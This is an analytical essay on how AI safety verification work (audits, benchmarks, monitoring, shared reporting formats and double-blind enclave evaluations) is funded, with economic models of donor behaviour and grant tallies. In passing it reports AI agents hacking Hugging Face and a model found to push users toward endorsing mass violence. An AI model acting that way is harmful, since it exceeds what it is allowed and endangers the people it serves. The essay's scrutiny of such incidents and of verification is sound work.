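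Other funders are short of staff as well. Manifund found that the OpenAI Foundation had publicly named only three people working on AI resilience, though it was recruiting for 15 roles in November. In July it hired Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences, where he had led the AI safety programme. By 1 November Schmidt had not announced any awards from its three AI safety calls of 2026, although decisions on two were due in the summer. Belinsky's departure may have contributed to the delay, but so may an unusually large number of applications.

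SFF's 2026 main round recommended more than twice as much funding as the upper end of its estimate. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward. He did not blame a lack of administrators, but running a much larger round for two funders instead of one is the kind of work that requires them.

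Lightcone Commons openly charges for grantmaking. It adds a 5% fee to each grant, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. A donor who wants grantees to receive $1m therefore pays $1.05m, of which the fee is about 4.8%. The full fee on the $45m expected in the first round would be $2.25m. The actual sum will be lower because Lightcone discounts the fee for large funders and, according to Manifund, agreed to waive it for the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution of about $2m.

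Donors can easily compare a fee of this kind with no fee, while the cost of Coefficient's staff does not appear on a grantee's award letter. If donors to AI safety resemble the people in the overhead experiments, some will prefer a platform that charges nothing, even if it chooses worse grants. The fee has not kept every smaller donor away, since the first round's funders included two individuals listed at about $100,000 and $200,000, though donors of that size may react to a fee differently from someone giving $200.

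### Whether the funders are averse to overhead

A funder that refuses to pay a university more than 10% for overhead may expect to get the same research for less money, so a written limit does not prove that the funder has overhead aversion.

Coefficient limits overhead for universities, which have high standard rates and other income to fall back on, but gives general support and operating grants to organisations that have neither. "Overhead aversion" therefore describes its published behaviour poorly. The main uncertainty is how it treats overhead in private, because a grantmaker who reviews a nonprofit's budget line by line can limit overhead as much as any published cap, and Coefficient does not publish the budgets it cuts or rejects.

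Schmidt Sciences, Foresight, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Astera fit the description better, because they apply their limits to nonprofits too. Bargaining explains these limits less well, since most small research groups don't have a 60% overhead rate for funders to bargain down. The funders may dislike overhead, or they may have copied a customary number.

There is less evidence about small donors. The experiments on other charities suggest that many small donors would avoid paying for overhead, but none of those experiments used AI safety organisations. In a fundraising appeal on Manifund, Foresight Institute asked for $1m to regrant and said this would double what it could distribute "without increasing our overhead by a lot", which suggests it expected readers to care about overhead. Its argument is sensible because it concerns the overhead added by distributing more money rather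 than the average overhead.

Low overhead rates are therefore most likely to harm organisations that rely on project grants from several of the smaller funders and have no general support. More money from Coefficient would solve their problem, unless they are also trying to cap its share of their income. In that case they need unrestricted money from another funder, but the smaller funders' written rules mostly allow 10% for overhead.

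## Why verification work appeals less to donors

An audit or a shared set of tests is a direct cost, so a 10% limit on overhead doesn't stop a funder from paying for it. Donors may still prefer other projects because verification's successes are hard to see, a check can undermine a comforting belief, each funder may wait for another to pay for shared tools, and much of the money goes on staff and paperwork. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from elections, development aid and direct-mail fundraising rather than AI safety.

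### Successes that nobody sees

Suppose an AI company has a 3% chance of releasing a model that causes a serious incident, and an outside test would cut this to 1%. In 97 cases out of 100, nothing would have gone wrong even without the test. In two cases the test prevents an incident, but to most people these look just like the other 97. In the last case the incident happens anyway, and the test looks like a failure. If an incident costs $1bn, the test is worth $20m on average, yet its supporters may never be able to show that it prevented any harm.

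Healy and Malhotra found a similar problem in American politics in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compared natural disasters, government spending and election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness avoids about $15 of future damage, so a government that spends to win votes will spend too little on it. Preparedness received only 3% of federal disaster money between 1985 and 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

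Voters might ignore preparedness because they don't value it or because they know little about it. Route Fifty describes a later study that supports the second explanation. In that study, people opposed preparedness spending because they lacked information and had misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience with disasters. If donors are similar, explaining clearly what an evaluation prevents might persuade them, while living through an AI incident might not.

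But the comparison with AI safety donors is loose. A voter judges a whole presidency with one vote, while a grantmaker may spend days on a single proposal. AI safety donors have also chosen a cause that consists almost entirely of prevention. Research on deception in AI models, like an audit, succeeds when no harm occurs, so the difficulty of seeing success cannot by itself explain why a donor would prefer research to audits. Both kinds of work also have visible output, since researchers produce papers and techniques and evaluators produce reports.

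Some audits are also highly visible, especially those that follow an incident. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Lab, which publishes summaries of AI research and policy. Such an investigation resembles disaster relief more than preparedness, because people already knew that something had gone wrong. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which a preventive check would need to examine.

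### Checks that spoil a comforting belief

In the standard model of warm glow, a donor's satisfaction depends on how much she gives. Niehaus (2020), in *A theory of good intentions*, instead assumes that it depends on what she believes her gift achieved. Her total satisfaction is

u(d) + v(d, θ)

where d is her gift, u(d) is her satisfaction from her own side of the bargain, including the money she has left, and v(d, θ) is the glow from what the gift achieves. She doesn't know θ, which describes how well the project works, and she may never find out. She therefore believes the most pleasant value of θ that the evidence does not rule out. More evidence can only narrow the range of things she is able to believe.

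Suppose a project has an even chance of working. The donor gets 10 units of warm glow from believing that it worked and none from knowing that it failed. Without a check, she believes it worked and gets 10. If someone checks the project afterwards and tells her the result, she gets only 5 on average, so she would pay to avoid the check.

Now suppose she will learn the result whatever she does, and she could give to a safer project worth 4 units instead. She would want to see the result before giving, because being able to switch to the safer project after bad news raises her average from 5 to 7. Niehaus proves more generally that the donor avoids all feedback on past gifts and wants information before giving only to the extent that it predicts feedback she cannot avoid.

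Some evidence fits this model. In several laboratory experiments that Niehaus cites, people preferred not to learn how their actions had affected others. Only 3% of American donors even claim to have compared the effectiveness of different charities. The Hewlett Foundation ended a $12m programme to promote evidence-based giving after concluding that most donors weren't looking for the evidence. But Niehaus acknowledges that a person giving $50 may skip the research simply because it takes too long. Donors' ignorance is therefore weak evidence that they are avoiding bad news.

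The model also predicts what charities will choose to publish, which depends on their donors' motives:

- If donors care about how well off the recipients are, the charity raises more by showing how needy the recipients are and keeping quiet about its own effectiveness.
- If donors care about the difference their own gift makes, the charity does best by publishing nothing, since they already want to believe that the need is great and the charity effective.
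- If donors give out of guilt, they would like to believe that the need is small and that helping is useless. The charity raises more by publishing evidence on both.

Competition between charities does not remove these incentives, according to a summary of a talk by Niehaus.

An evaluation can even reduce the total good done while improving the donor's choice. Suppose a donor gives $10 for each unit of good she thinks a dollar will do. Cause A might do 10 units per dollar but really does 2, and cause B reliably does 4. Without an evaluation, she assumes A does 10 and gives it $100, which does 200 units of good. With one, she switches to B but gives only $40, which does 160 units. Niehaus suggests this may be why people who know their own project is ineffective hesitate to say so, since they fear discouraging support for the whole area.

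In AI safety, the model applies to some kinds of verification better than others. A donor who funds an audit of OpenAI is checking the company's claims, not her own gift, so a bad result need not spoil a belief she enjoys. A test of a safeguard whose development she funded is more likely to do so, because it could show that her gift didn't help. If the model is right, safety organisations should also find it easier to raise money for tests showing that AI systems are dangerous, which demonstrate a need for safety work, than for tests of whether their own safeguards work.

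*It pays to be ignorant* (Pritchett, 2002) looks at the people who promote a programme rather than those who fund it. These "advocates" have to keep their budget, and a credible estimate of what the programme achieves could lose them support. Suppose the advocates of a job training scheme suggest that it raises wages by 20%, and some funders would withdraw if they thought the gain was below 10%. A rigorous trial might find a gain of 6%, so the advocates are safer without one, even if they sincerely believe in the scheme.

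Staff inside aid agencies can have similar incentives. According to Boston Review, staff at the World Bank and the US aid agency USAID were rewarded for getting programmes running rather than for learning whether they worked. Pritchett's argument fits AI companies more closely than it fits AI safety donors. A company that promotes its model as safe based on its own tests could lose from a credible outside test. The company may therefore not want to pay for verification, which gives donors a reason to do so.

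### Putting the evidence in a fundraising letter

*The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) tested how donors respond to evidence that a charity works. Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that advises microfinance lenders in poor countries, sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 past donors in two rounds, in June 2007 and October 2008. The standard letter told the story of one woman the charity had helped. The other version kept most of the story but included a passage on scientific studies of the charity's work. In 2008 this passage described a randomised trial in which women offered the charity's loans and training had 16% higher profits than women who were not.

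On average the evidence made almost no difference. About 17% of recipients gave something, whichever letter they received. But the effect on the chance of giving rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each doubling of the donor's previous gift. It was close to zero for people whose last gift was around $24, negative for those who had given much less and positive for those who had given much more.

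This pattern is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but when Karlan and Wood split the donors into four groups by previous gift, the effect was not significant in any one group. There is therefore stronger support for a difference between large and small donors' reactions than for the claim that the evidence persuaded large donors to give more. The pattern was also stronger among people who had given in the past year. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* suggests that frequent donors were more likely to read the letters.

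Karlan and Wood explain the difference with a version of impure altruism:

U = c + βA(γg) + (1 − β)eW(g)

Here c is the donor's own consumption and g is her gift. The altruism term, A, has weight β and depends on what the gift achieves, which is g multiplied by the charity's effectiveness, γ. The warm glow term, W, depends only on g and is multiplied by e, her emotional connection to the charity. Evidence raises γ but may lower e, because statistics distract her from the story. A donor with a high β may then give more, while a donor with a low β gives less or nothing.

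A simpler explanation, though, is that small donors may have been reacting to the loss of the story rather than to the evidence. The charity cut some emotional material to make room for the research, including, in 2007, a scene in which the woman's young son runs up to hug her. Large donors may also be better educated, and Karlan and Wood could adjust for education and income only by using neighbourhood averages.

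The experiment only partly tests Niehaus's theory. The letters reported good news from studies that had already finished, so the experiment doesn't show whether donors would pay for a check whose result could be good or bad. Even the "large" donors had given tiny amounts by the standards of the funders who dominate AI safety, because the charity used a different mailing for people who had given more than $100. Concluding from the trend that professional funders like evidence even more than these donors did would mean extrapolating far beyond the data.

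### Waiting for another funder

Shared tools can go unfunded even if everyone wants them. Suppose a common format for AI safety tests would cost $1m to develop and would save each of five evaluators $300,000. The format would be worth $1.5m to the group, but no evaluator would pay for it alone. Boston Review describes the same problem in development aid, where an agency that ignores the benefits to others may decide that an evaluation isn't worthwhile. This should not deter a funder who cares about the whole field, since she would count all five savings.

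Funders who care about the whole field can still fail to coordinate. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* gives a hypothetical example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to give, they have reason to give nothing and support another charity instead, so neither has an incentive to be honest about their plans.

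Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1m, and both think a $1m evaluation tool is worth 10 units. Each also has a second choice, which they value at 8 units and the other values at 3.

| What happens | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays for the tool, Bob funds his second choice | 13 | 18 |
| Bob pays for the tool, Alice funds her second choice | 18 | 13 |
| Each pays half and gives the rest to their second choice | 15.5 | 15.5 |
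| Neither pays for the tool | 11 | 11 |

Alice and Bob give away everything they have and disagree only about what to fund next, whereas an ordinary free-rider gives less to keep money for herself. If they agreed about the value of each other's second choices, it would not matter who paid for the tool. Each would rather pay for it than see it go unfunded, since 13 is better than 11. The main danger is therefore delay, as each waits in the hope that the other will pay. Effective Altruism Concepts points out that if both wrongly expect the other to pay, their shared favourite gets nothing.

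Delay matters more for an evaluation tool than for many other projects, because a test finished after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it. Verification also has more potential funders than most AI safety work, since AI companies and governments use the results too, so a donor can wait for them, as well as other donors, to pay. But waiting for others to pay could also delay a popular research project.

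A large funder can reduce the problem by "splitting", which means committing in advance to pay a fixed share of a funding gap. If it instead fills whatever gap remains after others have given, known as "funging", a small donor's dollar just saves the large funder a dollar. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argues that splitting can still have part of this effect when gaps carry over from one year to the next. If the large funder always pays half, a small donor who gives $1 this year reduces next year's gap by $1, and so the large funder's next gift by 50 cents.

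Good Ventures has faced this problem with the charities that GiveWell recommends. In 2016 it switched to a budget that did not depend on the size of the charities' funding gaps, according to a note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). Other donors then had less to gain by holding back.

Coefficient Giving directs so much of the money in AI safety that it can hardly expect another donor to pay for an expensive tool, which makes a tool it values less likely to go unfunded. Smaller funders have more reason to wait, because Coefficient may well pay. If they assume it will, tools that Coefficient overlooks or undervalues may still go unfunded.

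### Costs that look like overhead

A test carried out in 2026 helps show why verification is expensive. An outside evaluator usually tests a commercial AI model through the company's servers, so the company could see the questions and might train a later model on them, even by accident. The evaluator could keep the questions secret by running the model on its own machines, but the company would then have to hand over the model's *weights*. These are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and they are among the company's most valuable secrets.

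In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way around this trade-off, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call a double-blind evaluation. It uses a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The chips also sign a digital fingerprint of the software, so that each side can check what the machine will do with its data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process:

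1. The company and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents the enclave.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. The company uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, along with the code for running them. Either side may hide parts of its code, provided that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
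5. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from an unused part of AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

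The security features add less than 5% to the computing, according to NVIDIA measurements that Trask and colleagues cite. Trask and colleagues say the "primary bottleneck" is the human coordination needed for legal agreements and code review. They had seen the same problem in a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used an old public model and just five rows of test data, and MINT Lab reports that the secure computation took just over a minute.

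Trask and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the coordination, but an invented example shows how it could take up most of the budget. If a test needs $10,000 of computing, the enclave's security features add less than $500. Two lawyers and two engineers working for a month on the agreements and the code, at $15,000 each, cost $60,000.

The software also needs upkeep. The enclave ran PySyft, which the nonprofit OpenMined has been developing since 2017. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists practical problems that academic research had mostly ignored, such as how to work with a company's firewall and what to do when two organisations update their software at different times. Solving these problems is essential but hard to present as a discovery.

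The budget for a test like this includes lawyers, coordinators and software maintenance, which look a lot like overhead to a donor. In the Irish experiment, people disliked paying for compliance almost as much as for other overhead. If donors judge an evaluator's budget the same way, they may prefer a project that spends most of its money on researchers or computing. A professional grantmaker is less likely to make this mistake, because she can ask why the test needs lawyers.

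The first users of a new method also pay more of these costs than later users, who can adapt an agreement that two other organisations have already negotiated. Trask and colleagues ultimately want a standard process that needs almost no human effort, like the one behind the padlock icon in a web browser. Funders therefore have another reason to wait, since somebody else may pay the lawyers for the first agreement.

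We cannot estimate the general cost of verification from one pilot. The model was small enough to run on a single chip, and the next step is to use clusters of machines for larger models, where computing may be a bigger share of the cost. Many of the people who wrote the report also work for the organisations that built the system. But the pilot's shortcomings support their view that skilled labour was the limiting factor. For example, some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted this.

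### Reasons to doubt that donors are the obstacle

Professional funders have good reason to like verification, because they want to know whether the organisations they support are achieving anything and whether AI models are becoming more dangerous. Niehaus's model predicts this, because a grantmaker who has to review last year's grants will learn of any failures anyway, and so benefits from a check before she commits the money. If she always learned the full truth afterwards, she would value information just like someone who cares only about results.

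Coefficient Giving also shows that a large funder will pay for unglamorous tools. OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving's "multi-year commitment to secure evaluation infrastructure" with taking PySyft from early prototypes to the 2026 pilot. This is only one example, and it comes from a grantee thanking its funder, but the project had nearly all the features that are supposed to put donors off.

Evaluations also produce numbers a donor can publish. A test showing that a new model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 20% a year earlier, is easier to explain than most research on AI safety. But some of the work may lack this appeal. The double-blind pilot produced no public score for Gemini because AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, according to MINT Lab.

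Published scores can also mislead. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one AI company tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best result. They also cite evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators can protect a test by holding back some questions, as MLCommons does, but they have to keep writing new ones. Donors who like numbers may prefer launching a new test to maintaining an old one.

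Verification may be limited by access to models rather than by money. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) reports that outside assessors are mostly confined to *black-box* testing, in which they see only what goes into a model and what comes out. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, auditors can typically use only the public version of a model and are rarely allowed to examine its training data or code. An evaluator with such limited access could double its budget and still be unable to answer some of the most important questions.

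For example, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants outsiders to examine models partway through training because it expects some warning signs to appear then and disappear before release. MINT Lab reports that Apollo is optimistic about the cost, since the work could run alongside training without delaying a release. But a grant to Apollo cannot provide the access this work requires. The AI company would have to share intermediate versions of the model and, for a fuller assessment, its training data and internal decisions.

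There is less evidence on whether evaluators are short of staff, but AI companies have to supply some of the labour. The double-blind pilot needed Google's lawyers, engineers and security staff. A donor can fund AVERI's side of the negotiations but can't make Google assign staff to them.

However, money can help to secure access. Companies refuse to hand over model weights because they fear losing valuable secrets, and an enclave reduces that risk. Donors who funded PySyft helped make possible a test that a company might otherwise have refused. But a company that is afraid of what an evaluator might find, as Pritchett's theory would predict, has little reason to agree, however secure the enclave is.

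## What AI safety funders have paid for

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) counted the technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, had made so far that year. Evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing models) took 68% of the money. The post argued that this was too much, and that very little went directly into making AI systems safe.

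That figure is evidence against a general shortage of money for verification, but it covers only one funder in one year, and it depends on which grants were public and how the critic sorted them.

### Sorting grants by kind of work

A funder's public list usually gives each grant's recipient, amount, date and title. Manifund's *Trace*, a database launched in August 2026, combines more than 20 sources, including funders' lists, tax filings and disclosures by recipients. It tags grants by cause, such as AI safety or animal welfare. AI does most of the tagging, and Manifund warns that some tags may be wrong. The cause tags also don't show whether a grant paid for an audit or a training course, so finding that out requires reading the titles or looking up the projects.

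The category "evaluations" is too broad to show whether verification is underfunded. It can cover new benchmarks, audits, monitoring, common formats for reporting results, and maintenance that keeps existing tests usable, such as correcting faulty questions. A funder could spend generously on new benchmarks and almost nothing on the rest.

General support is the hardest money to categorise, because one grant can pay for several kinds of work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) handled a similar problem by giving a range for each cause. The minimum includes only organisations that clearly worked mainly on that cause, and the maximum adds those that might have received money for it. AI received between $28.2m and $30.6m of the roughly $34m that SFF gave. The range is narrow because most of SFF's grantees clearly work on AI. A range for audits would be much wider, because many organisations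 that do audits also do research.

Broad categories can completely hide spending on verification. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), one person's dataset of about $764m in itemised grants, classes $326.1m as "field-building". That figure includes large government programmes such as the taskforce behind the UK's AI Security Institute, although the institute is best known for testing models.

The lists also have large gaps. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's two relevant public lists showed $286.9m of grants for 2026 by mid-October, but Coefficient says it committed $352m to AI safety in August alone. Older figures change too. The 2025 total on one of the lists fell from $97.0m in mid-September 2026 to $85.0m a month later, probably because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

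Some funders publish almost no details. Trace estimates that AISTOF has given $47m since it began, but itemises only 9% of that. *Announcing Trace* explains that the compilers include such guesses because they "think guesses are more helpful than nothing". A guessed total helps measure the size of the field, but it doesn't show what kinds of work the money funded.

### The 2024 count

The critic downloaded Open Philanthropy's grants list, kept the grants on risks from advanced AI and removed those for policy work. The remaining grants totalled $28m and apparently covered about ten months. The critic then used mostly the grants' titles to sort them into categories such as evaluations, interpretability (studying how models work internally), robustness and field building, and acknowledged that there were errors.

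The 68% share is about $19m, most of it connected to a single call for proposals. Open Philanthropy opened the call in November 2023 to fund benchmarks for AI agents, and closed it in July 2024 after making $25m in grants. That is more than the $19m counted, perhaps because some grants were dated 2023 or were not yet on the list.

The 68% figure could be far from the full-year share. Coefficient's chief executive later put its 2024 spending on technical AI safety at $46m, which is $18m more than the critic had counted. Evaluations received about 41% of the larger total if none of the extra $18m went to them, and about 80% if all of it did. Even this range is rough, because the two totals may define technical safety differently. Still, evaluations are unlikely to have been a neglected part of the funder's technical work that year.

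Applicants to the call had to create a new set of tasks and report how at least one AI agent performed on it. Most grants were to be between $300,000 and $3m and last six months to two years. The aim was to find out whether agents could soon do consequential things such as automate research or steal large sums.

The call funded tests of what AI agents can do. It excluded tests of their values and of whether they refuse harmful requests, so it did not pay for checks on companies' claims about their safeguards. It also excluded improvements to existing benchmarks, unless the result was a new benchmark.

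Critics also worried that benchmarks would help companies build more capable agents. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected to a grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a benchmark of software engineering tasks, because the professor leading it was also developing agents. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk of speeding up AI and decided that the benefits outweighed it. If the critics are right, some of the money counted as verification may have increased the risks from AI. That would be a reason to fund different tests, but it wouldn't change how much funding testing has received.

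Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, issued a broader call for proposals in early 2025. It wrote that the current approach to evaluations was not mature enough for the role governments expected it to play. Besides harder benchmarks, it asked for research on how to interpret results and for ways to give outside evaluators better access to models. The topics also included shared infrastructure and verifiable auditing. The call closed in April 2025. The funder had evidently noticed that new benchmarks were not enough, but the call doesn't show how much money each topic received.

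### Why one year's figures mislead

In the 2024 count, Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for work other than evaluations fell from $62.1m in 2022 to $43.4m in 2023 and a projected $10.8m in 2024. On these figures, evaluations took a large share partly because other technical safety grants had shrunk.

Grantees' budgets may have fallen much less, because grant lists usually record all of a multi-year grant in one year. A group that received three years of funding in 2022 would still have been spending it in 2024. A single large grant can also distort the trend. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6m in 2016 to $43.2m in 2017, but $30m of the 2017 money was one grant to OpenAI.

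Revenue figures in tax filings can also mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10m in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and treats the drop as a sign of how fragile independent safety work is. But Redwood still spent $2.9m in 2024.

American accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record an unconditional multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it. Suppose a donor pledges $9m in December 2023, payable in three yearly instalments of $3m. The nonprofit reports $9m of revenue for 2023 and nothing from that donor in the next two years, although it receives $3m a year and can spend steadily.

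Redwood's filing doesn't list its donors, so it doesn't show whether this happened. The known grants make it plausible that Redwood was spending money it had received earlier. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records that Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4m in 2021, $10.7m in 2022 and $5.3m in 2023. A donor who saw only the 2024 revenue might have concluded that Redwood was close to collapse, or that its funders had lost confidence in it.

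The same thing could happen in reverse with Coefficient's latest grant to Redwood, worth more than $70m over two years. If Redwood records all of it in 2026, its revenue may appear to collapse in 2027, in the middle of its largest expansion. A donor judging whether an organisation is short of money should look at its spending, reserves and grant lengths as well as its revenue.

### Epoch AI and long-term monitoring

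In 2026 Coefficient approved $68m over three years for Epoch AI, the best-known organisation monitoring AI trends. This is more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch is using the money to roughly triple its capacity, expand its data and benchmarking work, and study the economics of AI. It is growing fast even though donors' preference for new projects seems likely to make monitoring harder to fund, since a dataset on AI trends is useful only if someone keeps updating it.

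Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more by date and often by purpose. Coefficient's grants before the renewal total $25.1m, including $2.74m in March 2026 for a public tracker of AI data centres and $600,000 for computing in July. The page lists the renewal as $22.7m in October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of the $68m Coefficient announced, so it is presumably the first year's instalment. A total for 2026 grants would therefore be $45m higher if based on Coefficient's announcement rather than Epoch's page.

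Epoch has little backing from donors other than Coefficient, which supplied about 96% of the money from gifts with published amounts, counting only $22.7m of the renewal. The remaining gifts, about $2.2m, included $646,000 from SFF in 2026 and two grants from Sentinel Bio, worth $165,000 together, to track AI models used in biology. Epoch also earns money from companies and government bodies, but the page doesn't list the amounts.

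Epoch's funding shows that at least one large funder will pay for monitoring over several years, mostly as general support, but not that monitoring appeals to many donors. If Coefficient lost interest, the other donors on the list would have to increase their giving many times over to replace its grants.

### A sample of grants from 2026

There is no reliable breakdown of all 2026 AI safety grants by kind of work, partly because many are missing from public lists. The table instead covers eleven grants worth about $312.5m. These are the four AI safety grants whose amounts Coefficient gave in its September 2026 announcement, the two grants it made to Epoch in 2026 before the renewal, and all five grants that Founders Pledge reported for the first half of the year.

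Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on giving and runs its own funds. Its grants are small, but *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) gives the amount and purpose of each. Few other sources let readers classify grants without guessing.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | What it pays for | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | Resolution | $160m | Alignment research | Research |
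| Coefficient | Redwood Research | Over $70m | Expansion over two years | Research, perhaps some audits |
| Coefficient | Epoch AI | $68m | Expansion over three years | Monitoring, benchmarks, economics |
| Coefficient | Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10m | Mathematicians working on AI safety | Research |
| Coefficient | Epoch AI | $2.74m | Data-centre tracker | Monitoring |
| Coefficient | Epoch AI | $600,000 | Computing | Monitoring or benchmarks |
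| Founders Pledge | FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests for manipulation by AI | New tests |
| Founders Pledge | Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination between about 130 organisations | Not verification |
| Founders Pledge | Apart Research | $200,000 | Tests for manipulation by AI | New tests |
| Founders Pledge | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications | Not verification |
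| Founders Pledge | EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Dashboard for comparing results | Common format |

If Redwood counts as research and Epoch as verification, research gets 77% of the money and verification 23%. These shares depend mostly on a few large grants. Excluding Resolution would raise verification's share to 47%. Counting Redwood as verification would raise it from 23% to 45%, but this would overstate verification funding. Redwood helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but it is mainly a research organisation.

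The sample is also far from random. Coefficient chose its four examples to show how ambitious its grants had become, and smaller grants for tests or audits would not have served that purpose. The 23% therefore describes only these eleven grants and is not an estimate for the whole field.

Only about $3.5m of the verification money can be matched to a specific kind of work: $2.74m for monitoring, $700,000 for new tests and $63,000 for a common format. The other $68.6m went to Epoch, which can divide it between monitoring, new benchmarks, upkeep of old ones and economic research. More detailed grant records would not allow a finer breakdown, because general support is meant to let Epoch choose how to spend the money.

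The sample leaves out SFF, which recommended $63.1m across 115 grants in its 2026 main round. SFF reports the round by track (Main, Freedom and Fairness), not by type of work. The Freedom track received $31.2m, compared with an estimate of $2m to $4m, but that doesn't show how much of the round paid for verification. SFF's gifts to Epoch were general support, so even a full list of recipients would leave much of the money unclassified by type of work.

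### Which kinds of verification get little money

New tests are not thinly funded by this field's standards. The 2023 call alone paid out $25m, and grants of around $1m were common enough that Open Philanthropy gave $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group for another set of tests of language models. Other funders like them too. The projects in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include a benchmark from Nemesys Insights and evaluations of AI agents by SecureBio. (The Forum is an industry body whose members are AI companies.)

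Founders Pledge's grants suggest why tests can attract donors. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. Founders Pledge says Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has an interest in presenting its grantee well, but this is a success donors can see and understand. The new funding also had a deadline, because FAR.AI and Apart were preparing tests for the EU AI Office before it gained enforcement powers in August 2026.

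Grants for common reporting formats are much smaller. Evaluators publish results in papers, leaderboards and companies' own reports, often without recording the test conditions, so one model can get different scores on the same benchmark. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members, built a data standard to make results comparable, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted it. A $63,000 grant, about an eighth the size of FAR.AI's, pays for a public dashboard that uses the standard.

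The grant may have been adequate, since the coalition had already built its standard and a dashboard may not cost much more than $63,000. But the work may still be underfunded, because a government body already uses the standard, and the only grant for it in this sample is smaller than one researcher's salary at many AI companies. Other shared infrastructure gets more money, including OpenMined's software for secure evaluations, which Coefficient supports.

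Funding for maintenance is even harder to find in the records. Epoch lists $70,000 from Coefficient in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A month later it received $8.5m in broader support, some of which may also have paid for upkeep. Manifund lists a $20,000 grant in October 2025 to Inspect Evals, a shared library of tests. Neither the FrontierMath grant nor the Inspect Evals grant would pay a full-time engineer in San Francisco for a year.

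Spending little on maintenance can be sensible if tests go out of date quickly. The best models scored below 2% on FrontierMath when it first appeared, and Coefficient noted in its 2025 call that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 25%. Once models get nearly everything right, a harder test is more useful than a corrected version of the old one. But this is a weaker reason to neglect shared software, which evaluators need whichever test they run. A new test also doesn't help governments that still rely on an older one. British and American government testers used Cybench and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

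No grant in the sample has an audit as its stated purpose. The sample probably understates the money available for audits, because METR, which tests unreleased models, gets its funding from donors outside it, and organisations such as Redwood can pay for investigations from general support. SFF has also announced a prize of $5m to $20m for starting inspections between AI companies, focused on security risks before a model's release. The prize could become a large source of money for audits, but companies must first agree to let inspectors in.

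Funders have given tens of millions of dollars for new tests, and one has made a large grant for monitoring, so the record does not support the claim that verification as a whole is underfunded. The claim is more plausible for common formats and maintenance, and uncertain for audits.

Grant databases record only successful proposals, so a category might be small because funders turned good projects down, because nobody applied or because the work was cheap. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a rejected request that shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Coefficient declined to give $1m to Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety work, and AI companies later released similar features. The founder concluded that the funding system produces too little of the work the field most needs. A grantmaker could instead conclude that the companies would have built the tools anyway.

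## Verification paid for by donors

If an AI company pays for its own audit, people may doubt the result. Donors can pay instead, but many of the people who want to fund AI safety made their money in AI companies. An evaluator that refuses their gifts has fewer donors left. Two American nonprofits, METR and AVERI, have set different limits on whose money they accept.

### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them. It also investigates incidents and reviews companies' own risk assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of the risk from agents that the companies use internally.

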